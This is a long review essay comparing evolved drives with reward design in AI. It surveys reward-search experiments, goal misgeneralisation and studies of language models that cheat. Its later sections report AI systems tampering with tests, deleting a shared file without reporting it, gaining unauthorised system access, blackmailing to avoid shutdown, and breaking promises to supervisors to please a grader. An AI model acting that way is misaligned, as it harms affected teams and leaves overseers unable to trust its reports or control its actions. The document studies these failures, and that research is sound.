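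Rayo and Robson's animal and the agent in the three-state world both care about the true objective. The agent's proxy gave the true reward 98% of the weight. The important difference is that the animal chooses its foraging hours only once, and its drive discourages too many hours as well as too few. The agent can collect the same extra reward again at every step, so even a small one eventually adds up to more than a large reward that comes rarely.

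The source of the proxy also matters. If selection set the rewards in the three-state world by their results, some liking for the means could survive. With M at 200 and ε at 0.01, the agent still moves on to the goal if the reward for being in the instrumental state is below about 1.98. A lineage with a stronger liking would never reach the goal and would die out. The proxy that Marklund and colleagues study comes from people's choices instead, and nobody has adjusted it based on its results.

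Even a well-adjusted proxy reward can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose selection has given the agent a reward of 1.5 for being in the instrumental state, which is harmless at first. Then leaving the common state becomes half as likely, with ε at 0.005. The highest safe reward falls to about 1, so the agent stays in the instrumental state forever. It gets a true reward of −1 per step, when it could still have averaged nearly 1.

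Reliable contraception changed the human world in a different way, much like adding the option to stay in the instrumental state.

Engineers can reward a means without this danger. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting the reward repeatedly without arriving. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a bonus for progress leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent loses the bonus when it loses that progress, so that riding in circles earns nothing extra.

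Hunger is somewhat self-limiting, because an animal that has eaten its fill has to get hungry again before it can enjoy another meal as much. The desire for money or status has no such obvious stopping point. Simulations can help answer whether selection reliably produces rewards that stop at the right point.

### Conditions for a proxy to hold or fail

A proxy is more likely to serve the true objective when:

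- the easiest ways to raise it also serve the objective;
- anything valuable that it omits either doesn't compete with it for resources or costs too much to be worth having;
- the agent can't keep collecting reward for a means without going on to the end;
- selection or a principal has adjusted it according to its results, in conditions that still hold.

It is more likely to do harm when:

- it omits something whose complete loss would outweigh any gain, and the agent is powerful enough to cause that loss;
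- the true objective offers large rewards that come rarely, while the proxy also rewards a step towards it that the agent can repeat at will;
- the agent or its surroundings have changed in a way that opens up cheaper routes to the proxy;
- nobody can tell that the true objective is suffering until it is too late to stop.

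## Simulations in which evolution picks the reward and learning does the rest

Researchers can't rerun natural selection to see how reliably it produces drives like hunger, but they can simulate a similar process on a computer. An outer search tries many rewards and keeps those whose learners reach the highest fitness. Each inner learner has no access to fitness and only tries to maximise the reward it was given. When a learner does badly, researchers can check whether its reward was poor or it failed to maximise a good one.

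David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both evolution and learning in 1991. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees for shelter. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021), each creature had two neural networks. One produced rewards, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed. Populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the experiment than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population for far longer and it eventually died out, but that alone doesn't show that its rewards caused the extinction.

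### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this arrangement into a general problem. It starts with a learning agent, a set R of rewards the agent could have, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness, F. The optimal reward is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r, and E is the average over environments and luck. "Arg max" selects the reward with the highest average F. F is measured over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so a reward that quickly leads to decent behaviour can beat one that leads to perfect behaviour too late.

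R always includes fitness itself as a reward, so the optimal reward can never do worse than fitness. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether it would do better.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a small grid and water in another. Fitness was the number of time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one made being both hungry and thirsty slightly worse (−0.05) than being only hungry (−0.01), and every reward that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. But only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent was hardly ever thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

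Those rejected rewards are proxy failures, and the fault was in the rewards, since the agents did what they were rewarded for. The best reward looks fairly robust by comparison. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, an agent that kept learning would do best to stop going to the water and stay by the food, because relieving thirst adds only 0.04 per step to a hungry agent's reward, while a step without hunger gives at least 0.5.

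In another experiment, described more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the food was inside two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded eating and penalized the moment of opening a box less than ordinary hunger. Agents with this reward function spent their early life playing with the boxes, and when food appeared they already knew how to get it. When food was available throughout life, the best reward function gave a positive reward for opening a box, though a smaller one than for eating.

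Rewarding a means can be disastrous if an agent can collect the reward forever without achieving the end it serves. These agents couldn't do that so easily, because a box stayed half-open for only one step and eating at that moment brought a further reward. The balance between the two rewards still mattered, since some of the rejected reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time without stopping to eat.

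### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

A foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues is the clearest case of an agent doing terribly with a perfect reward. A worm was at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The agent couldn't see the worm until it reached it. It planned carefully, but with a model that predicted what would happen next from the current observation alone, so it expected to find worms where it had found them before.

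With a reward for eating and nothing else, which matched fitness exactly, the agent got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a novelty bonus:

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. This agent ate about 409 worms. Its model was just as wrong, but the bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

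The fitness-based reward therefore failed because of the learner's limitations. An agent with unlimited time and an accurate picture of its situation could learn to maximise fitness from a reward for fitness alone. Real learners have short lives and faulty models, and a different reward can compensate for these, much as Samuelson and Swinkels's drives compensate for poor judgement. Ng, Harada and Russell's progress bonus wouldn't have been enough, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the problem was the policy that looked best under this agent's model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conclude more generally that designers should choose an agent's goals to suit its limitations instead of simply giving it their own. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* identifies three settings where searching for a reward should be especially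 useful, and most animals face all of them: varied environments, changing environments and short lives.

A reward that compensates for a weakness can hurt the agent once the weakness is gone. With the weights above, choosing an action last taken 20 steps ago over one taken 5 steps ago adds about 0.148 to the reward, as much as eating a worm does. If the agent became able to see worms from a distance, it would still have a strong incentive to wander.

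Muszyński and colleagues found an odder example in the video game Pong. They searched eight simple rewards for the ones that best led an agent to win, to lose or to keep the ball in play. For losing, the search settled on giving no reward at all, because an agent that never learns to play loses nearly every point. Several other rewards did about as well, and the search broke ties at random. Giving no reward worked only because the agent started out unable to play, since an agent that already knew how would have no reason to start losing.

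### Rewards that work for other learners

Singh and colleagues had to try rewards one at a time, which limited them to simple ones. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to produce the reward and trained the network by gradient descent, based on how well agents did over their whole lives. The network received the agent's whole history so far, so the reward could change as the agent gained experience.

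In one world, object A was worth between −1 and 1 and object C between 0 and 0.5, with both values varying from one life to the next. Object B was always bad. The learned reward encouraged each new agent to try A and C, then to keep returning to the better one. In another world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward began to discourage agents from going to the object they currently favoured, and they adapted quickly when the swap came.

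Zheng and colleagues then changed the learner by reversing the effects of its movement controls, giving it four new diagonal moves, or replacing its learning algorithm. The learned reward still helped in every case. Two other methods, which passed on a ready-made policy instead of a reward, did poorly when the controls were reversed. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge of what to do, which a reward conveys, from knowledge of how to do it, which a policy conveys. A reward for reaching an object still applies when the agent has to move differently. An inherited policy is quicker to use, though, and one of the policy methods did better than the learned reward when nothing changed.

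This gives some support to the idea that evolution resembles reward design, since one set of inherited rewards can guide learners with different abilities. But Zheng and colleagues changed how agents could act without changing what was worth pursuing. If A and C had stopped swapping, a reward trained with the swap might have discouraged agents from pursuing the better object.

### A reward for copies of one's genes

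Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did away with the outer search by writing a reward that was meant to match fitness from the start. Let k(i, j) be the fraction of genes that agents i and j have in common. At each step, agent i receives

rᵢ = Σ k(i, j), summed over every living agent j

The reward that Abrantes and colleagues describe gives full weight to the agent itself and to any exact copy of it, and half weight to an agent that shares half its genes. This resembles the weighting by relatedness in Hamilton's rule. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will be alive afterwards, with later copies counting for less. No animal could have such a reward, because animals can't count their genes in the population or see past their own deaths.

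They tested it in a world where agents gathered food, attacked each other and had offspring. The simpler version had five families, and all the members of a family had the same single gene. The agents first learned to survive, and to attack anyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they began to reproduce, families grew crowded, and violence between relatives peaked. Then they learned to recognise relatives and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Lives became shorter, but the population grew.

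The reward counted relatives throughout. The early killing of relatives was therefore a failure of learning, and more learning corrected it. The later cannibalism, by contrast, increased both the reward and the number of copies.

For comparison, Abrantes and colleagues evolved policies directly with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly samples new settings near the ones that have worked best. These families swept across the world in a diagonal line, which was an efficient way to harvest food when they had it to themselves. When Abrantes and colleagues put them in the same world as families trained on the kin-based reward, they quickly died out. Selection for family size had produced a policy that failed against new competitors. (CMA-ES wasn't designed for settings with several competing populations, so this was not its best showing.)

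The reward also doesn't match fitness exactly, because it counts copies, while selection favours genes that increase their share of the population. Abrantes and colleagues suggest trying a reward based on the growth rate of an agent's genes instead, partly because maximising an expected number can lead to extinction when the risks are large. The gene that led to either 1 or 9 offspring, depending on chance, illustrates this problem.

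### A search that passed one test and failed another

None of these experiments added a shortcut after the search had chosen the agents' reward. Metoyer did so in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026). In an earlier experiment, Metoyer had given agents a reward designed by hand to work like an appetite, along with an action that reset their needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving their task. The new experiment tested whether a reward chosen by search would be less vulnerable to such a shortcut.

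Metoyer used small puzzle worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent earned the ordinary reward for solving the puzzle plus an extra reward based on four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door. Each need h starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. The agent's total drive is

V = Σ wh²

where w is the weight of each need, and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. The search chose a weight for each need, how much the event relieved it and how quickly it grew back, making twelve numbers in all. A weight could be negative, in which case relieving the need was unpleasant.

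Metoyer compared CMA-ES with random search, using each method to try 120 rewards. For each reward, Metoyer trained three agents on each of two puzzles. The reward's score was the agents' average success rate over all of training, so faster learning raised the score. Metoyer then retested each method's top three rewards with new agents and kept the best one from each method. The search and retests took 1,560 training runs in total.

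Before starting the search, Metoyer posted the code, the statistical tests and the rule for choosing winners in a public repository. Fixing these in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards from the many that a search over rewards produces. Metoyer predicted that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on all three puzzles, including one that neither search used.

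The table gives average success rates for the final test, with 20 new agents for each combination.

| Extra reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Chosen by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Chosen by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

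Both searches found rewards that helped greatly. On the held-out puzzle, the CMA-ES reward did better than the random-search reward, the novelty bonus and no extra reward, as predicted. On the puzzles used in the search, it was not reliably better than the random-search reward. The search scores were also misleading. All three CMA-ES finalists had scored higher than all three random-search finalists, but the order reversed when Metoyer retested them.

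Random search may have done well because it had to get only a few choices right. Metoyer suggests that four mattered most: positive weights for picking things up and for using doors, and no regrowth of either need. A random candidate gets all four right one time in 16, so 120 candidates should include seven or eight that do. If that is right, natural selection might also find useful drives without much refinement, at least where a few simple preferences are enough.

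The CMA-ES reward transferred only partly to the new puzzle. By the end, only 4 of the 20 agents with that reward were solving the puzzle reliably, compared with all 20 that had the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an unfair advantage, because Metoyer had specified which events mattered. Apart from exploring, it rewarded only picking up the key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES reward rewarded opening a door of any kind, but only the first time in each episode. KeyCorridor has several doors, so an agent may have already received its door reward before it reached the locked one. Metoyer didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the fault was in the reward, which suited puzzles with a single door.

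### The reset button

For the second test, Metoyer trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey, a puzzle where that reward had already worked, but added an action that set every need to zero without penalty. The average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136. All 20 agents learned to solve the puzzle reliably without the reset, but only 4 did with it. The agents with the reset also did worse than the agents with no extra reward in the earlier test, who averaged 0.286. Metoyer had planned this comparison in advance but registered no statistical test of it.

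Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights alone. All four were positive, so pressing the button at the start of an episode immediately gave the agent 0.64, the most extra reward it could get in an episode.

The button seems to have made the puzzle harder to learn, rather than making the agents prefer the button to the puzzle. Because the extra reward had a ceiling, an agent could have pressed the button once, solved the puzzle and collected nearly all of both rewards, so solving the puzzle was still part of the best policy. But after a press, picking up the key and opening the door no longer earned any reward, because those needs were already met and never returned. The reward had helped beginners by leading them through the puzzle one step at a time, and the button removed that guidance.

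The agents' behaviour fits this reading. Late in training they pressed the button on 7.9% of time steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their choices also stayed much closer to random than those of agents without the button. This looks more like a failure to learn than an addiction to the button. Both the reward and the learner were at fault, because the reward favoured skipping the steps and the learner never found the policy that would have earned the most reward.

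A better learner might have overcome the button, but it would have made things worse in the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, where an agent that maximised its reward perfectly would do as badly as possible.

Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains", and recommends including any exploits that designers can foresee. The twelve numbers could have encoded a reward that discourages pressing the button. Suppose the needs to pick things up and to use doors each have a weight of 0.4, dropping has no weight, and the need for new views has a weight of −1 but never changes by itself or through events. The first pickup and the first use of a door could then each add 0.1 to the reward, while pressing the button at the start would subtract 0.05. Nothing in the search favored such a reward, because no button existed while it was running.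 Nobody has tested whether agents would learn well from it.

The test covered only one puzzle, one reward and one learning algorithm, and pressing the button carried no penalty, whereas most real shortcuts carry some. But the button was a new option, as contraception and calorie-free sweeteners were for humans, whose drives evolved without them. The experiment shows that good results under the old conditions can reveal very little about what will happen when a new option appears.

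### Evolving objectives with no fixed target

*Habitats*, also from November 2026, removes the fixed measure of fitness. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) of Google DeepMind evolved a population of rewards written as short computer programs. Each reward trains its own agent, and then every agent is scored under every reward. A reward survives only if its own agent scores highest under it and beats random behaviour. One language model reviews the results, chooses parents and describes what to try next, and another writes the new reward programs.

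The objectives that emerged for Cheetah, a simulated running robot, included a coordinated backward gallop, a low crawl, and jumping on the spot. In a world of playing cards with no built-in rules, an early reward for arranging cards in ascending order led to more elaborate games involving evenly spaced numbers, primes and divisibility.

"Emerged" needs some qualification, because the idea for the backward gallop came from a language model trained on human writing, which gave the instruction to create a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". When Bolouri and colleagues tried three language models in the card world, the strongest produced by far the most varied behaviour. Blind mutation would probably have produced fewer recognisable sports and games.

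In one run, an agent trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver scored higher on several other rewards than the agents trained specifically on them. Those rewards died out, and the population was less varied until the language models introduced new combinations. The lost rewards may have been good objectives, but with limited training, an agent did better on them by pursuing a different one. The same effect appeared in Singh and colleagues' experiments, where rewarding the desired result directly wasn't the best way to get it.

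Nothing outside the population defined success, so it makes little sense to ask whether these rewards stayed aligned. The survival rule favours objectives that an agent can learn and that no other agent in the population serves better, whether or not anyone would want those objectives.

Bolouri and colleagues did apply one outside standard, a set of ten card tasks chosen before evolution began. They took 15 surviving agents from each run, stopped them from learning further, and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 episodes of training on a new task, the controller beat agents trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in about 62% of comparisons. This fell to 53% when they removed the language model that planned the search, and to 47% when each new reward was also written without reference to earlier ones. These results come from only three runs of each method.

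The agents' skills were useful for tasks that their rewards didn't cover. But the controller learned from the new task's reward and used the old agents only as tools, so their objectives didn't have to match the new one. An animal has no such controller to override its drives when they stop being useful.

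## Whether trained AI models pursue stand-ins for their objective

A model that passes a coding test by tampering with it is exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. Even when the reward is correct throughout training, a model can learn to pursue something that merely went along with it, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The two failures can be told apart by score, because a model that cheats still scores well, while a model with a misgeneralised goal scores badly once pursuing that goal no longer earns the reward. We should expect cheating if evolution resembles reward design, and goal misgeneralisation if it resembles training.

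### Agents that ran past the coin

The clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation come from small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

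When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, so a badly written reward can't explain the failure. This result favours the training mapping. Pope's objection to the human example doesn't apply here, because the same trained agent acted in both the old and new conditions.

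However, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without reward information. A little variety can therefore rule out a wrong goal when developers know which two things to separate. Variety was less effective in a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner. That agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

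Langosco and colleagues also tested something similar to the thought experiment about red doors. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the developers intended, because nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

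In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned a reward only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

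"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these agents had. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the area the critic rated highest, so the two parts had learned different stand-ins. Running right may have been little more than a flexible habit, much like the adaptations that Yudkowsky thinks organisms execute. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so it can't show that a trained system will search for new ways to reach a wrong goal.

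### Cheating on the measure

Language models produce many more examples of apparent cheating, but the cause is often harder to identify. Suppose a model speeds up a program, and the new code passes every test but fails on an untested input. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that the model may have exploited a weakness in the tests or may have failed to generalise beyond them, and neither requires deliberate deception.

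The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

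| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ widely even between models from the same company, so training a modern agent doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating. This gives some support to the view that developers can influence what they get. But Gray Swan tested the models only after training, so the rates don't show that flawed rewards caused the cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. It could have learned to do this from a reward that ignored other teams, or from a correct reward in training tasks that never involved other teams.

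The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Cheating can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

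A more worrying possibility is that learning to cheat changes a model's conduct in general. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to exploit coding tests also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.)

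The misbehaviour spreads less if the instructions during training say that the shortcut is allowed. The reward and the cheating can be the same in both cases, but the model behaves differently elsewhere. This difference supports Turner's point that one can't simply read a learner's values off its reward. The result also fits the engineer mapping, because a flawed reward started the trouble. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about the cheats beforehand.

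Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

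A desire for acceptance could explain much of this, but most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected, so some were probably just imitating. Vaid's results also make it risky to treat a cheating rate as a fixed trait of a model, because the same model can cheat rarely when working alone and most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a more direct way to test what a language model is following. If the grader and the developers want the same thing, a model that cares about either will behave the same way, so the researchers changed what the model believed each wanted. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, implying that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents implying the reverse.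 If each copy switches to the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

The method must set the two preferences against each other because, in early trials, models that learned about only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

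They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included capabilities training but no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

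| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version therefore mostly broke its promise when the documents described the leadership as wanting honesty, and mostly kept it when they described the leadership as caring more about the task. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat. The behaviour of these versions shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

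These results don't fit the usual evolutionary story very well. Humans didn't evolve to want fitness, partly because their ancestors had no concept of it. A language model can represent the fact that it is being scored, so training can favour aiming at the score itself. Davis's pessimist dismissed the idea that a mind trained on a reward will pursue that reward, but o3 seems to have moved some way towards doing so. This is an unwelcome version of "you do get what you train for", because a model that aims for a high score will do what its developers intend only when it predicts that a grader will reward doing so.

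Giving the model more varied tasks helped in CoinRun but may not help here. A model that works out what each grader rewards will score well on every task, so training puts no pressure on it to change. It might score well on safety tests for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-5.5 recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test, and chose the user's style. Gray Swan's low cheating rates could partly reflect the same ability.

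The method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, like the agent that waits for training to end before going to corner B. It also can't show whether a model that ignores the grader has the intended goal or a misgeneralised one. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they are weak evidence of how the released model behaved.

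### Whether intended values carry over

Safety training might still give a model values that it keeps in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach a goal or avoid shutdown by doing something wrong. In one, the AI finds out about an engineer's affair and can use it for blackmail.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

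In a quite different kind of training example, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these conversations worked as well with about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) as training on the temptations had with 85 million, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The result depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

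In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with little to prepare it for acting on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think it resorted to blackmail because it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, rather than because a flawed reward had taught it to. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If they are right, Claude was neither cheating on a reward nor pursuing something that had accompanied reward in training.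 Evolution offers no close parallel, because animals aren't born knowing stories about how creatures like them behave.

The success of the advice examples favours the more hopeful view that developers can teach principles as well as actions. But the first experiment supports one of the pessimists' premises, that a model can behave correctly in training and very differently elsewhere. Similarly, after training on synthetic temptations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. One possible reason, according to Højmark and colleagues, is that such training teaches a model what graders reward in a particular setting without changing its preferences.

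An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) is an even closer parallel to the red doors. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about the values their developers intended. Two models could then end up with different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents had been used. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the same training can support more than one set of values. But the researchers controlled which set the model adopted, which Davis's optimist says developers can learn to do.

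Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less optimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement, not an experimental result, but Lindsey works at the company that developed the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey and *Teaching Claude Why* can both be right if most training changes behaviour narrowly and a few methods change it more broadly.

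Some fixes do carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the experiment is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for.

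For a more general test, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would express the true objective as a large collection of specific requirements, train the model on some of them, and test it on others drawn at random from the same collection. In their driving example, one requirement might concern stop signs and another rare hazards. Each requirement has its own pass mark, so very smooth driving on an empty road can't make up for hitting a pedestrian.

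Each failure's score is the square of how far the model misses the pass mark, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the simplest formula, about 3,500 fresh requirements, with ten examples of each, are enough to estimate how much worse the model does on the whole collection than on the part it trained on, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The method also needs the same number of new examples from the requirements used in training. The guarantee covers only the collection, so if nobody includes a requirement about what the model should do when it has a real opportunity to take control, passing the test guarantees nothing about that situation.

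### Looking for a goal inside the model

All these experiments infer a model's goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues formalise this inference by comparing how likely a series of moves would be from an agent pursuing some goal and from a device that merely reacts to what is in front of it. In a simple grid world, they found it almost certain that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent. But the calculation uses only the path, so it would give the same result for a system that planned its route and one that had memorised the right move for every square.

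Language models often write out their reasoning, which seems to offer a better view of how they choose their actions, though the written reasoning may not determine what they do. After training on the advice examples, Claude listed five options in the blackmail scenario, starting with blackmail, and chose to accept the shutdown. That looks very much like the search through possible plans that Hubinger and colleagues use to define an optimiser. But Højmark and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to what the model finally does, and that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

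Researchers have therefore begun to examine activity inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found different internal patterns for tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a cheating rate, but it doesn't establish that the model was searching for ways to get a high score, because a learned habit of checking how a task is scored could depend on the same representation.

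## Whether the principal can correct the proxy in time

Developers who find that a model has learned to please its grader can change the reward and retrain it. Natural selection also keeps acting on drives that no longer serve fitness, but it takes many generations to change them. The harm a bad proxy does depends partly on whether the principal can correct it faster than the agent's environment changes.

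### Whether births will recover

People who have large families despite contraception pass on more of their genes than people who don't. If part of the difference between them is genetic, each generation should contain more people inclined to have large families, and births should eventually rise. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add this reasoning to the United Nations' population forecasts. Those forecasts assume that a country's fertility settles around a long-run average once its fall in births is complete. Collins and Page replace the average with a standard equation for the evolution of heritable traits:

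change in fertility per generation = h²(θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. θ is the average size of the family a child comes from. It is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. With the spread of family sizes Collins and Page assume, θ is always one child larger than f. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation.

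One model projects world fertility of 2.21 births per woman by the end of this century instead of 1.82, and European fertility of 2.46 instead of 1.83. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* dates the upturn in the model's world fertility to around 2060.

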